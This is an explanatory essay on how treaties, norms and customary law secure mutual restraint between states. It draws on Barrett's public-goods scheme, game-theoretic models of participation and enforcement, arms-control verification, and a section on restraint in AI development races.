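# Treaties, Norms and Customary Law as Tools of Mutual Restraint Between States

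## What is a mutual-restraint public good, and why do states fail to provide it?

A mutual-restraint public good is a benefit that every country enjoys and that exists only while states refrain from a given act. The usual example is the non-use of nuclear weapons, which benefits even countries that have none. The economist Scott Barrett set out the idea in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). He lists three tools for securing restraint: treaties, norms and customary law.

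### Public goods and global public goods

Economists call a good public if it is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can be prevented from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives national defence as a standard case, because an army that protects one resident also protects the neighbours, and no resident can opt out. Some goods have only one of these properties. A film in a cinema is non-rival but excludable, because the cinema can turn people away, while a fishery open to everyone is non-excludable but rival, because every catch leaves fewer fish.

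A global public good, such as a stable climate, has both properties worldwide. No one can keep a country from enjoying it, and one country's enjoyment does not reduce another's.

Since those who contribute nothing enjoy the good anyway, everyone is tempted to leave contributing to others. Economists call this free-riding. When the good is restraint, a state free-rides by benefiting from other states' restraint without practising it. Governments can tax their own people and punish those who break the rules, but nobody can do that to states. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), notes that a third party able to enforce agreements could make cooperation possible even when states have a strong self-interest in not cooperating, but that no such party exists between countries.

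### Barrett's five types

Some global public goods are much easier to supply than others, and Barrett sorts them by whose effort counts. This is a shortened version of the scheme, which AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reproduced in full in an essay.

| Type | What supply depends on | Examples | Shared financing needed? | Enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one state or group | Asteroid defence, knowledge | Yes, if states supply it together | Not normally |
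| Weakest link | The state that does least | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | In some cases | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Aggregate effort | The total of all states' efforts | Slowing climate change, protecting the ozone layer | Yes, with rich states helping poor ones | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | States not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons, non-proliferation, test bans | No | Yes |
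| Coordination | States doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time or building oil tankers | No | No, once enough states take part |

A state that could deflect an asteroid would probably do it to protect itself, and the rest of the world would benefit without contributing. Polio, by contrast, survives if even one country fails to eliminate it. Climate change falls in between. As Anomaly (2009) pointed out in a review of Barrett's book, Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter much, so efforts to limit climate change can succeed without them.

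Mutual restraint itself needs no financing, because it only asks states not to do something, though checking that they comply does cost money. States must still give up whatever the act would have gained them. A state that gives up nuclear weapons saves the expense of an arsenal but loses a deterrent, which many governments value more. Enforcement is hard because a country may gain a good deal from breaking the rules, for example by testing a weapon in secret. Nobody has to police the measurement of time, since a country gains nothing by keeping its own.

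### The N-state game

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, describe the standard model of the problem, and a simple version of it fits restraint well. Each of N states decides whether to restrain itself. Restraint lowers a state's own payoff by 1 and raises every state's payoff, including its own, by b. The game is a dilemma when b is below 1 and bN is above 1, a condition Barrett (2016) also imposes in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*. A state then loses by restraining itself, although the world as a whole gains.

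If m other states restrain themselves, a state gets b(m + 1) − 1 by doing the same and bm by breaching. Breaching therefore gets it 1 − b more, however many others restrain themselves.

With N = 100 and b = 0.3, the payoffs look like this.

| Other states restraining themselves | Payoff from restraint | Payoff from breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 50 | 14.3 | 15 |
| 99 | 29 | 29.7 |

In every row, a state gets 0.7 more by breaching than by complying. All 100 states therefore breach and end up with 0, when each could have had 29 if all had complied. If only one state breaches, it gains 0.7 and the other 99 lose 0.3 each, or 29.7 in total.

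This is the prisoner's dilemma with many players. Talk alone does not solve it, because after 100 states have promised restraint, each still gains 0.7 by breaking its promise. Retaliation can help if the states face the same choice repeatedly, but in a large group it is poorly targeted. Barrett and Dannenberg contrast this with trade, where a country can answer a tariff with a tariff on the offender. A state that answers a breach of restraint with its own breach hurts everybody. In the example, three states would have to abandon restraint to take more than 0.7 from the original breaker, and they would also take 0.9 from each of the 96 bystanders. Some cooperation survives without outside enforcement, but with these numbers a self-enforcing treaty settles at only four members.

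### When the obstacle is trust

Restraint can also fail among states that do not want to cheat. In an assurance game, each state prefers to restrain itself if it trusts the others to do so, and prefers to breach if it does not.

The political scientist Robert Jervis borrowed the classic illustration from Rousseau. Hunters surround a stag. If they all hold their positions, they all eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so nobody gains by deserting a hunt that will succeed. The hunt can still collapse, because a hunter who expects someone else to desert does better to desert too. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) gives some ordinary reasons to expect desertion, such as that another hunter might misunderstand the situation, lack self-control, or distrust someone else in the party. Voicing that suspicion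 makes desertion more likely.

States also have reason to be nervous because a government that sincerely favours restraint cannot bind its successors, and because much of what a state does to make itself safer makes its neighbours less safe. Jervis calls this second problem the "security dilemma". He cites a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, whose author compared what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia built one, or if both did. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off, but if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. The author concluded that building was better on balance, but left out the possibility that neither side would build.

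The two games call for different remedies. In the dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs to make breach less attractive or restraint more attractive. In the assurance game, the payoffs are already good enough but the states lack confidence, so verification (checking that others are keeping an agreement) might be most of the remedy. Real cases tend to combine the two problems. Barrett, in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, attributes the difficulty of enforcing emission limits both to free-riding and to each country's unwillingness to cut without assurance that others will. On nuclear weapons, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy research institute, attributes the aversion to even balanced mutual restraint partly to fear and partly to a reluctance among adversaries to compromise, at home as well as abroad.

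How much trust a state needs before it restrains itself depends on what happens to it if that trust is misplaced. A hunter who will starve without food today may abandon a group hunt even if he trusts the others. Jervis applies this to the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead meant near-certain catastrophe. People who disagree about how much harm cheating would do will disagree about restraint, even if they agree on how likely the other side is to cheat.

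### Goods that erode and goods that break

The N-state game assumes that each breach does the same small amount of damage. Some restraint goods behave roughly like that. Each nuclear test in the atmosphere adds some fallout, and a test ban that one state ignores still prevents the other states' tests. Non-proliferation has also eroded gradually. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested nuclear weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, but most countries still have none.

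The non-use of nuclear weapons may be more fragile. AI Impacts notes that a state thinking about using one has to consider that doing so might end the taboo on use altogether and bring on a nuclear war. If one breach destroys the whole good, the dilemma becomes an assurance game, and the good resembles a weakest-link good such as the eradication of a disease. Suppose the good is worth 30 to each of 100 states while all of them hold back and nothing after any breach, and restraint still lowers a state's payoff by 1. A state that expects the other 99 to hold back gets 29 by joining them and 0 by breaching, so it holds back. A state that is sure another will breach gets −1 by holding back and 0 by breaching, so it breaches too.

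Here, no state wants to cheat if all the others hold back, but restraint still takes considerable trust. If the other 99 states decide independently, restraint is worth the risk only when each is about 97% reliable. If each is 90% reliable, the chance that all 99 hold back is around three in 100,000.

Barrett's entries for mutual restraint fit less well when any one state can destroy the good. For weakest-link goods, his scheme allows some financing and includes UN Security Council resolutions among the tools. Both would make sense here, because the other states might find it worthwhile to pay or coerce the last holdout. But the analogy is limited, because the weak link in a disease campaign is often a failing state that cannot do its part, and money and doctors can help. A state that breaks a rule of restraint usually has plenty of capacity, which makes the breach dangerous.

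Two further things can push a brittle good back towards the prisoner's dilemma. One is uncertainty about where the breaking point lies. Nobody knows how many violations a taboo can absorb, and *Why Cooperate?* does not settle the question. According to *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, countries that know exactly where a catastrophic threshold lies have good reason to coordinate and stay below it, but uncertainty about the threshold brings the dilemma back. In the experiments it reports, people were unlikely to cooperate under that uncertainty. A state that believes the taboo will probably survive one more violation is in much the same position.

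The other is how much a state would gain by breaching. In the example, a state gives up 1 to keep something worth 30. If breaching would gain it 40, it will breach even if it fully trusts every other state.

Some restraints may also not be public goods at all. Barrett's book includes bans on biotechnology research among its examples of mutual restraint, and Anomaly objects to this. Many people have no informed view on therapeutic cloning or genetic enhancement, and some would want the benefits, so it is hard to say that a ban benefits everyone. Anomaly distinguishes outcomes people actually want from those that somebody's moral theory says they should want. The objection seems right, but it barely affects the nuclear cases, where almost every country would lose from a breach. It applies more strongly to technologies that promise large benefits as well as danger.

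### The three tools

A treaty is a written agreement, governed by international law, that binds only the states that consent to it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the parties to perform it in good faith. Negotiators therefore face two problems, getting states to join (participation) and getting them to keep to the agreement (compliance). *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* models countries that promise to match one another's emission cuts, and finds that if they are free to go back on the promise, negotiating does not change emissions. States have no court or police force above them, so they need a self-enforcing agreement, one that each party prefers to join and keep, given how the others would respond if it did not.

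A norm is a shared expectation about what states or other actors should not do. It need not be written down or legally binding. The taboo on using nuclear weapons is the best-known case. A norm can deter breach through penalties such as lost reputation or the hostility of other governments. In the example with 100 states, any such penalty above 0.7 would be enough to deter a state. A norm can also change what governments want. *Earth stewardship*, a 2022 article on climate and conservation policy, describes a world where each nation prefers to play its part if a majority of others commit to theirs. That preference turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem.

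Customary law is unwritten international law that grows out of general state practice, where states accept the practice as law. This acceptance, called *opinio juris*, is the belief that law requires or permits the practice, not merely that the practice is convenient. Customary law reaches further than a treaty because it can bind a state that has signed nothing. The main way for a state to avoid being bound is to become a persistent objector, by objecting openly and consistently while the rule is still forming. In an example from Barrett, Iceland claimed fishing rights out to 4 miles in 1930, 12 in 1958, 50 in 1972 and 200 in 1975, and other states eventually recognised the claim because custom was moving the same way. Custom is less useful for settling details. Barrett observes that it calls for "equitable utilization" of shared resources but leaves states to negotiate what is equitable.

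### Applying the scheme to AI

Transformative AI is AI that could change economies and the balance of power on the scale of an industrial revolution. The 2016 essay by AI Impacts was about a more extreme case, superintelligence, which is AI far beyond human cognitive abilities. The essay also assumed that governments would run the projects. But companies led the field then and still do, so any state that wants to practise restraint today has to restrain its firms too.

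The essay divides safe AI into parts and places each in Barrett's scheme. Preventing governments from capturing the benefits falls under mutual restraint. A government that controlled superintelligence might keep the gains for its own country or its allies, by building their interests into the system or by directing it outright, and other countries are safe from this only if every government capable of it abstains. Fear of this could start a race in which governments put speed ahead of safety, and the essay concludes that avoiding the race also requires mutual restraint. It treats the technical work of making AI safe as a single best effort, like asteroid defence. One capable country might well find it worthwhile to solve the problem alone, as long as no race is under way.

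That last condition makes the easier good depend on the harder one. The two restraint goods also fail differently. Restraint on racing seems to erode gradually, since each state that cuts a corner adds some risk. A single successful capture seems to be enough to end restraint on capture, and the state that succeeds could gain enormously, so trust alone would not secure that restraint.

On remedies, AI Impacts thought a world government was unlikely to arrive in time and noted that a treaty would still depend on states choosing to join. It had some hope for a taboo like the one against using nuclear weapons, perhaps supported by a treaty among the few countries able to build superintelligence. All of those countries would need to understand the danger about equally well.

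The idea that states have selfish reasons to share safety work has held up in part. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a meeting of scientists from several regions, holds that countries and companies should collaborate on certain safety research even when they see each other as competitors. Its candidates include some verification mechanisms, risk management standards and risk evaluations. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains why only some safety research is suitable. It agrees that breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) could be a single best effort. But it also describes a "safety-capability paradox", in which research into how a model works internally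 may help people both supervise it and build a more powerful one. A government that makes such a discovery has a reason to keep it secret from its rivals. Testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms are easier to share.

Blomquist and colleagues sort safety work into aggregate effort, weakest link and single best effort, but these categories leave out mutual restraint. They do describe a prisoner's dilemma in which states hesitate to invest in safety for fear that competitors will put the same resources into offensive AI. But investing in safety is different from restraint, because a state could spend heavily on safety while racing as fast as before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, distinguishes races, in which competition directly undermines safety, from failures of cooperation such as free-riding. It adds that a company that sincerely wants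 to be careful cannot credibly promise to stay careful without outside enforcement, and that elections regularly undo governments' commitments.

Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling AI safety a global public good spreads responsibility over every country when a few states and developers hold nearly all the power to act. They also report that developing countries may see safety requirements as an obstacle to their growth, much as they saw early proposals to limit emissions. Anomaly makes a similar objection about cloning, that a restraint some countries experience mainly as a loss does not straightforwardly benefit all.

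The concentration of power does make restraint easier in one way, though. The N-state game treats 100 states as equals, but far fewer states matter for restraint at the frontier of AI. Barrett finds that cooperation is easier among a few countries that deal with each other often, because they can reciprocate. If there are only two states, one can retaliate against the other for breaking an agreement without also harming 96 bystanders. Whether that is enough depends on how much each state thinks it would lose by waiting, and a government that expects the first transformative AI to determine the balance of power will put that loss much higher than 1.

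## How can a treaty hold states to restraint when no one stands above them?

The law of treaties settles when a state's promise becomes binding, what the other parties may do if the state breaks it, and how a state can leave the treaty. Whether states find it worthwhile to join and comply is a separate question, which economists and political scientists have studied mainly with game theory.

### From negotiation to entry into force

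Most of the rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which dates from 1969 and took effect in 1980. Its official British text is the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980). The International Trade Centre's LegaCarta guide, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, describes the Convention as a codification of customary law. If so, its rules largely apply even to states that never joined it.

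States negotiating a treaty first have to adopt its text. At an international conference, this takes two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. In other negotiations, every state taking part has to agree. Adopting the text does not yet bind any state. A treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter's principles, but the article containing this rule does not mention economic pressure.

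A signature alone can bind a state if the treaty provides for it. Many treaties also require ratification, a separate act by which the state confirms its consent. Between signing and ratifying, a state must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join. A government that signed a ban on a weapon and then rushed to stockpile that weapon before ratifying would probably violate this duty.

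When a treaty needs ratification, the negotiator must find terms that both foreign governments and the legislature at home will accept. *The Politics of Global Public Goods* (Harstad, 2024) draws on the political scientist Robert Putnam, who described this as a two-level game. If the legislature sees restraint as a greater burden than the negotiator does, it may reject a deal that the negotiators on both sides wanted.

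A state can also join a treaty with reservations, which are statements that exclude or change the effect of certain provisions for that state. It may not make a reservation that the treaty prohibits or that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. If a state exempts itself from a provision, the parties that accept the reservation are also exempt from that provision in their dealings with it. If only a few states negotiated the treaty and each consented on condition that the whole treaty would apply to all of them, a reservation needs every party's acceptance. An arms treaty among a few rivals would probably meet these conditions.

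A treaty takes effect on the terms it sets, often after a certain number of states ratify it. If it sets no such terms, it takes effect once all the negotiating states have consented to be bound. The parties must then perform it in good faith, and a government cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A rule in the treaty may later bind states outside it as customary law.

### Breach and withdrawal

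Under the Vienna Convention, a breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If there are only two parties, the other may terminate or suspend the treaty. If there are more, the others may do so by unanimous agreement. Any of them may also suspend the treaty for itself, without the others' agreement, if the treaty is one where a material breach by one party radically changes the position of all the others. Some treaties of restraint fit this description well, since a state that gave up a weapon because all its rivals had done so is in a very different position once one of them starts building it.

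All of these permit a state to stop complying. The Convention attaches no penalty to a breach, so its main remedy when one state abandons restraint is to let others abandon it too. This also harms the parties that complied.

A state may withdraw from a treaty under the treaty's terms, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state can withdraw only if the parties intended to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. A state that leaves is still bound by any duty it has under other rules, such as customary law. Exit clauses presumably make states more willing to join, but they also give a state a legal way to end its restraint.

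### How many states will join?

Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, worked out how large a treaty can become if it relies entirely on the parties' own interests. We can use the N-state game again, in which restraint takes 1 from a state's payoff and adds b to every state's payoff, including its own. Each state first decides whether to join the treaty. The members then choose together between restraint and breach, picking whichever gives them the highest joint payoff. Each outsider decides on its own and, as before, always breaches.

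If there are k members, each gets bk − 1 when they all restrain themselves and 0 when none of them does. They therefore go ahead only if bk is at least 1. The stable number of members is the smallest whole number k for which this is true. At that number, every member knows that if it left, the others would no longer find restraint worthwhile and would stop. If the treaty had more members than that, one of them could leave and the rest would carry on without it. (Barrett assumes that members need to gain something and not just break even, so his number is one higher when bk comes to exactly 1.)

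With 100 states and b = 0.3, the stable number of members is four. Three members would each get −0.1 from restraint, so they would not restrain themselves, but four members each get 0.2. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop restraining themselves and the one that left gets 0 instead of 0.2, so no member gains by leaving. An outsider already gets 1.2 from the four members' restraint and would get only 0.5 as a fifth member, so it has no reason to join.

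The four members and 96 outsiders gain 116 between them, when full restraint would have brought them 2,900.

Two states with b = 0.6 do much better. A state that restrains itself alone gets −0.4, but if both do it, each gets 0.2. If either leaves, the other stops and both get 0, so both stay. With no outsiders, the treaty secures all the possible gains. Barrett shows that this works for any two-state dilemma of this kind, but adding a single state can make it fail. With b still at 0.6, a third state would get 1.2 by staying out of the treaty and 0.8 by joining.

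The stable number also depends on how much is at stake. These are the results for 100 states.

| b | Stable number of members | World's gain from full restraint | World's gain from the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 2,900 | 116 |
| 0.06 | 17 | 500 | 85 |
| 0.011 | 91 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 0.0101 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

The less each state's restraint is worth to the others, the more states have to take part before any of them benefits. All 100 states join only when there is almost nothing to gain from cooperating. Barrett concludes that self-enforcing treaties can do least when the world most needs cooperation.

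The exact numbers are not forecasts, because Barrett treats all states as identical, which they are not. Harstad notes that a standard version of the model, in which each further contribution costs more than the last, allows at most three members, while some real coalitions are much larger. This led economists to extend the models. But the basic reasoning does not depend on the number. A state has little selfish reason to join a treaty if the other parties would behave the same way whether or not it joined.

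### Why joining is harder than complying

Scholars of international law have debated why states comply with treaties as often as they do. Abram and Antonia Chayes held that states mostly follow a norm of keeping their agreements, and that sanctions written into treaties are rare and seldom work. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance looks good because states tend to avoid demanding treaties. Barrett thinks both sides neglected the decision to join. Although there is a norm that states should keep the treaties they have joined, no norm obliges them to join in the first place.

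The result of four members assumes that the norm works perfectly, so that every member does what it agreed to do. The other 96 states still stay out.

Without such a norm, 100 patient states playing the game repeatedly could in theory sustain full restraint by threatening to abandon it forever after a single breach. Barrett doubts that anyone would believe the threat. Each of the other 99 states would lose 29 in every round by punishing the offender, and they could meet at any time and agree to resume restraint.

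A milder punishment is more believable. Under a strategy called Getting-Even, a state that has breached must restrain itself for as many rounds as it breached, while the others do not. In each of those rounds the offender gets −0.7 and every other state gets 0.3. The others will punish only if they would not do better by forgiving the offender and returning to full restraint at once. With four states, forgiveness would give each of them 0.2, less than the 0.3 from punishing, so they punish. With five, it would give each of them 0.5, so they forgive. The limit is therefore four states again, because a state that expects forgiveness has no reason to comply.

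The two versions agree because the worst a member can do to the others by cheating is what it would do anyway if it left. A threat that stops states from leaving will therefore stop them from cheating too. In this sense Barrett regards free-riding as the real constraint on cooperation. Once a treaty has dealt with it, compliance takes no extra effort. (The match is not perfect if cooperation has increasing returns, so that each state gains more from the others' restraint when it practises restraint itself.)

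This is convincing for carbon emissions but less so for weapons, because the model assumes that every state can see what the others do. A state that withdraws has to announce it, while one that cheats may hide the violation for years and use the time to build a lead it could not have built in the open.

Harstad calculates how likely detection must be for a state to comply. Suppose a state values next period's payoff at δ times this period's, and that cooperation ends if the others detect a breach. If the members have agreed on the contributions that are best for them jointly, the state complies only when the chance of detection is at least 1/δ − 1. That minimum is 11% when δ is 0.9 and 67% when δ is 0.6. When δ is below 0.5, even certain detection is not enough. A government that thinks it can soon win a decisive advantage, or that expects to lose office, may well have a low δ.

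### Changing the incentives

Negotiators can try to make joining more attractive with a minimum participation clause, but in Barrett's model members would keep to the clause only if its threshold were the stable number, which is four when b = 0.3. Suppose instead that the treaty takes effect only if all 100 states ratify it. If the clause held, each state would get 29 by ratifying and 0 by refusing, so all of them should ratify. But if 99 have ratified and one refuses, the 99 can drop the clause, go ahead on their own and get 28.7 each. The holdout can foresee this and expects 29.7. Most actual treaties end up with more parties than their minimum, and Barrett suggests that the clause usually just helps states coordinate.

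The clause is also weaker after the treaty takes effect. Under the Convention, as published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, a treaty does not end merely because departures leave it with fewer parties than it needed to take effect, unless its text provides otherwise.

Members can also pay outsiders to join. In the example, a fifth member would lose 0.7 by joining, while the four existing members would gain 1.2 between them, enough to compensate it. But the treaty needs only four members, so one of the original four could then leave without causing it to collapse. Side payments are more likely to work if the states that pay would restrain themselves whatever anyone else did.

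Trade restrictions can penalize states that stay out of a treaty. Suppose each member refuses to trade with outsiders, and this lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.01 per member. Joining still means giving up 0.7, so a state is better off inside only once more than 70 others belong. A minimum participation clause is more useful here, because states can wait to commit until enough others have. But members lose trade too, which raises the number needed. If they lose too much, outsiders will not expect them to keep the restrictions in place.

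The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, uses both payments and trade restrictions. Nearly every country had joined by the time Barrett wrote. He attributes much of this to the fact that a ban was worth far more than it cost, so much so that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The treaty therefore had relatively little to add in those countries. Negotiators had to persuade poorer countries to join, which took side payments, and to stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty. They restricted trade between parties and non-parties, and Barrett credits the threat of these restrictions with deterring free-riding and helping to enforce compliance. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change resembled the Montreal Protocol in several ways but had no such mechanism.

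Barrett classifies protecting the ozone layer as an aggregate effort, not a case of mutual restraint, and the difference matters when applying the lesson elsewhere. Chemical producers need markets, so cutting off trade removes much of the reason for staying out of the treaty. A state that wants to test a nuclear weapon isn't trying to sell anything, so other states would have to restrict trade in unrelated goods, at some cost to themselves. A government that thinks its security depends on the weapon may accept the loss. Nuclear powers have also rarely wanted to give up their arsenals, while the industrial countries wanted to give up the chemicals anyway.

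### What a violator stands to lose

According to *The rational enforcement of international law* (Thompson, 2009), the legal scholar Andrew Guzman attributes states' compliance with international law to reciprocity, retaliation and reputation. His theory does not assume that governments care about the law for its own sake.

Reciprocity restrains a state through the fear that if it stops complying, others will too. This works well for benefits that one country can withhold from another, such as fishing access, but badly for public goods, because nobody can exclude the violator from the benefits.

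Retaliation means punishing the violator in some other way, for example with trade sanctions. The punisher loses something by doing this, while every state that benefits from the rule shares in the result. In the 100-state example, each of the other states loses only 0.3 from a breach, so if a state would lose 2 by imposing an effective sanction, no state will impose it alone, even though together they lose far more than 2 from the breach. Thompson calls this the "sanctioners' dilemma".

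Thompson is more hopeful about enforcement than Guzman. A powerful state may have enough at stake to enforce a rule alone, especially if it expects one unpunished breach to lead to more. But other governments may see the sanction as aggression. In Thompson's model, the state imposes the sanction if ignoring the breach would hurt it more than the sanction and any political backlash combined. International institutions can reduce the backlash by making it clearer that the sanction enforces a rule. Such enforcement probably works best against fairly weak violators, because sanctions against a great power do more harm to the states that impose them, and there may be no state large enough to impose them.

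States may also choose to overlook a breach. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that the United States is usually reluctant to call out violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. It blames this on a wish to protect the arms control process. Barrett's reasoning suggests a more defensible motive, since a state that still benefits from what is left of an agreement would lose that benefit by ending it.

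The remaining reason for states to comply is reputation. Guzman (2006) argues in *Reputation and International Law* that a state known for keeping its word can make more credible promises, and so gets more from other states in return. Each state has a limit to how much it will give up to comply, and other governments try to estimate this limit from its behaviour. They revise their estimate only when the state does something they didn't expect, so Iceland would gain no reputation by keeping a promise not to invade Lesotho. Similarly, a state in a civil war would lose little by failing to meet its environmental obligations, because nobody expected it to meet them.

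This is a problem for treaties of restraint, because when a state has an obvious and overwhelming reason to cheat, everyone expects it to, and cheating hardly hurts its reputation. Guzman says that reputation affects decisions only at the margin, and that other concerns outweigh the law more often in national security than in trade. In an earlier article he went further and listed arms agreements among the topics that international law was unlikely to affect.

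Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, objects that Guzman counts only the treaties a violator might miss out on later. A state that breaks a security commitment also alarms other states, which may form alliances against it, build up their own forces or stop cooperating with it informally. These responses can harm it far more than losing a treaty. Blandford accepts that weapons banned by a treaty would cause some alarm even if they were legal. But he thinks a written limit gives other governments a common signal of when to worry and makes it easier for them to respond together. How much the breach itself adds to the alarm is hard to test, since a breach usually coincides with a shift in the balance of power. His argument at least shows that law can matter in security even when no one sues or imposes sanctions.

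### Bargaining over the terms

States can usually choose among many possible treaties, and they disagree about which is best. The political scientist James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides cooperation into bargaining over a deal and then enforcing it. Most earlier work had looked at enforcement and found that it gets easier when states care more about the future, because a cheat then has more to lose. Fearon agrees but finds that the same concern for the future makes bargaining harder, because a better treaty is worth holding out for if it will last for decades.

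In his model, two states prefer different deals, and both lose by waiting until one gives in. Suppose each deal gives the state that prefers it 0.7 a year and the other 0.3, and each state loses 0.5 a year while they have no agreement. If they do not settle at once, the expected delay in years is 0.25 divided by the annual rate at which they discount the future. They take two and a half years on average at a discount rate of 10%, and twelve and a half at 2%.

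The same patience would make the finished treaty much sturdier. Whether it holds also depends on how long a state can cheat unnoticed. Suppose a cheating state gets 2 a year until it is detected, and detection ends cooperation for good. At a discount rate of 10%, an even split holds if detection takes no more than about five years. The 0.7 to 0.3 split holds only up to about four, because the state with the smaller share is more tempted to cheat. Lopsided treaties are therefore harder to enforce, unless the disadvantaged state would suffer badly without one.

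Fearon also points out that states have no reason to negotiate seriously over a treaty they could not enforce. Most existing treaties are therefore ones that states expected to be able to enforce. Good compliance with these treaties is weak evidence that a treaty would hold where enforcement is harder.

### When inspection is itself a threat

Better monitoring lets states respond sooner to cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that even states that want restraint often refuse monitoring, because inspectors who visit a base to check for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

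Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. For an arms control deal to work, the watching state needs a good enough chance of catching a violation, or the other will cheat. But it must not learn so much that it would rather use the information to attack or out-arm the other state than keep the agreement. A deal is possible if the least monitoring that deters cheating is still safe for the state being monitored. If it isn't, there is no deal, however much both states would save.

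Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, even over a weapon that could shift the balance of power very quickly. The watching state would learn of any breach immediately and would be no worse off than if there had never been an agreement. Nearly all of the difficulty therefore comes from what else the inspectors might see.

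How easy it is to check compliance depends on the weapon and on the state. Large warships are easy to count from outside, so a limit on them may need no inspectors. Factories that produce nuclear material are big, few and slow, which makes them easier to monitor than the work of turning that material into weapons. That work takes less space and is easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing, so checking that nobody does it could mean searching many military bases. An open society also gives up less secrecy by accepting inspections, because much of the information is already public, than a country whose government hides the state of its army and economy from its own people.

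The paper's historical cases fit this pattern. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to ensure that Germany stayed weaker, while Britain feared that inspections would expose its military weaknesses. The most successful limits covered only large warships, which each side could count by spying. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons they could monitor from outside each other's territory, and agreed to inspections only when these seemed to reveal little else.

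Iraq, for example, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The United States had few other ways to learn about the programmes. Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. Without full access, inspectors could not convince other governments that the programmes had ended, and Coe and Vaynman count this among the causes of the 2003 war.

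These cases show that governments worry about what inspectors will see. They are weaker evidence that this is the main reason arms control is rare, because domestic opposition and hopes of superiority were also present in some of the same negotiations. Coe and Vaynman reply that a government that wants superiority should still prefer to get it cheaply through an agreement, and that domestic hawks would have less to object to if inspections could be both thorough and safe. The reply seems fair, but it assumes that the weaker side would sign an agreement that kept it weaker.

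Technology with civilian uses makes the problem worse, because a violation looks like ordinary business. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that states face a further dilemma because they want to limit the military uses without giving up the civilian ones.

A change of leadership or a period of unrest can make an agreement possible between adversaries who had none. In a later book on arms control, Vaynman argues that the uncertainty after such changes pushes states towards treaties. States that had relied on informal understandings write them down, with light monitoring, in case the new government does not honour them. States that had always expected to be cheated may take a chance on the new government, but they ask for intensive inspections.

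## How well have treaties of restraint worked?

The largest review of the statistical evidence found that, outside trade and finance, treaties have had no measurable effect on average. It covers few treaties of restraint, though, and most of what we know about them comes from individual cases.

### The statistical evidence

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties with more than two parties. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine their results. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier, the analysis covered 53 treaties. They dealt with the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance.

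The team converted every result to a common statistical scale so that it could compare, for example, a change in tariffs with a change in torture. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties in the other five fields showed no significant effect in the intended direction, and some seemed to do harm. For example, child labour went up after countries joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

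The team also found that enforcement was the only design choice associated with better results outside trade and finance. Enforcement here means that a court, committee or other authority can impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

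That conclusion rests on very few treaties. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, a news report on the study, 9 of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did 2 of the 5 environmental ones and none of the other 28. The finding about enforcement outside trade and finance comes from those two environmental treaties, which may have differed from the rest in other ways too. Since no security treaty in the sample had penalties, the study cannot show whether penalties would make a weapons treaty work better.

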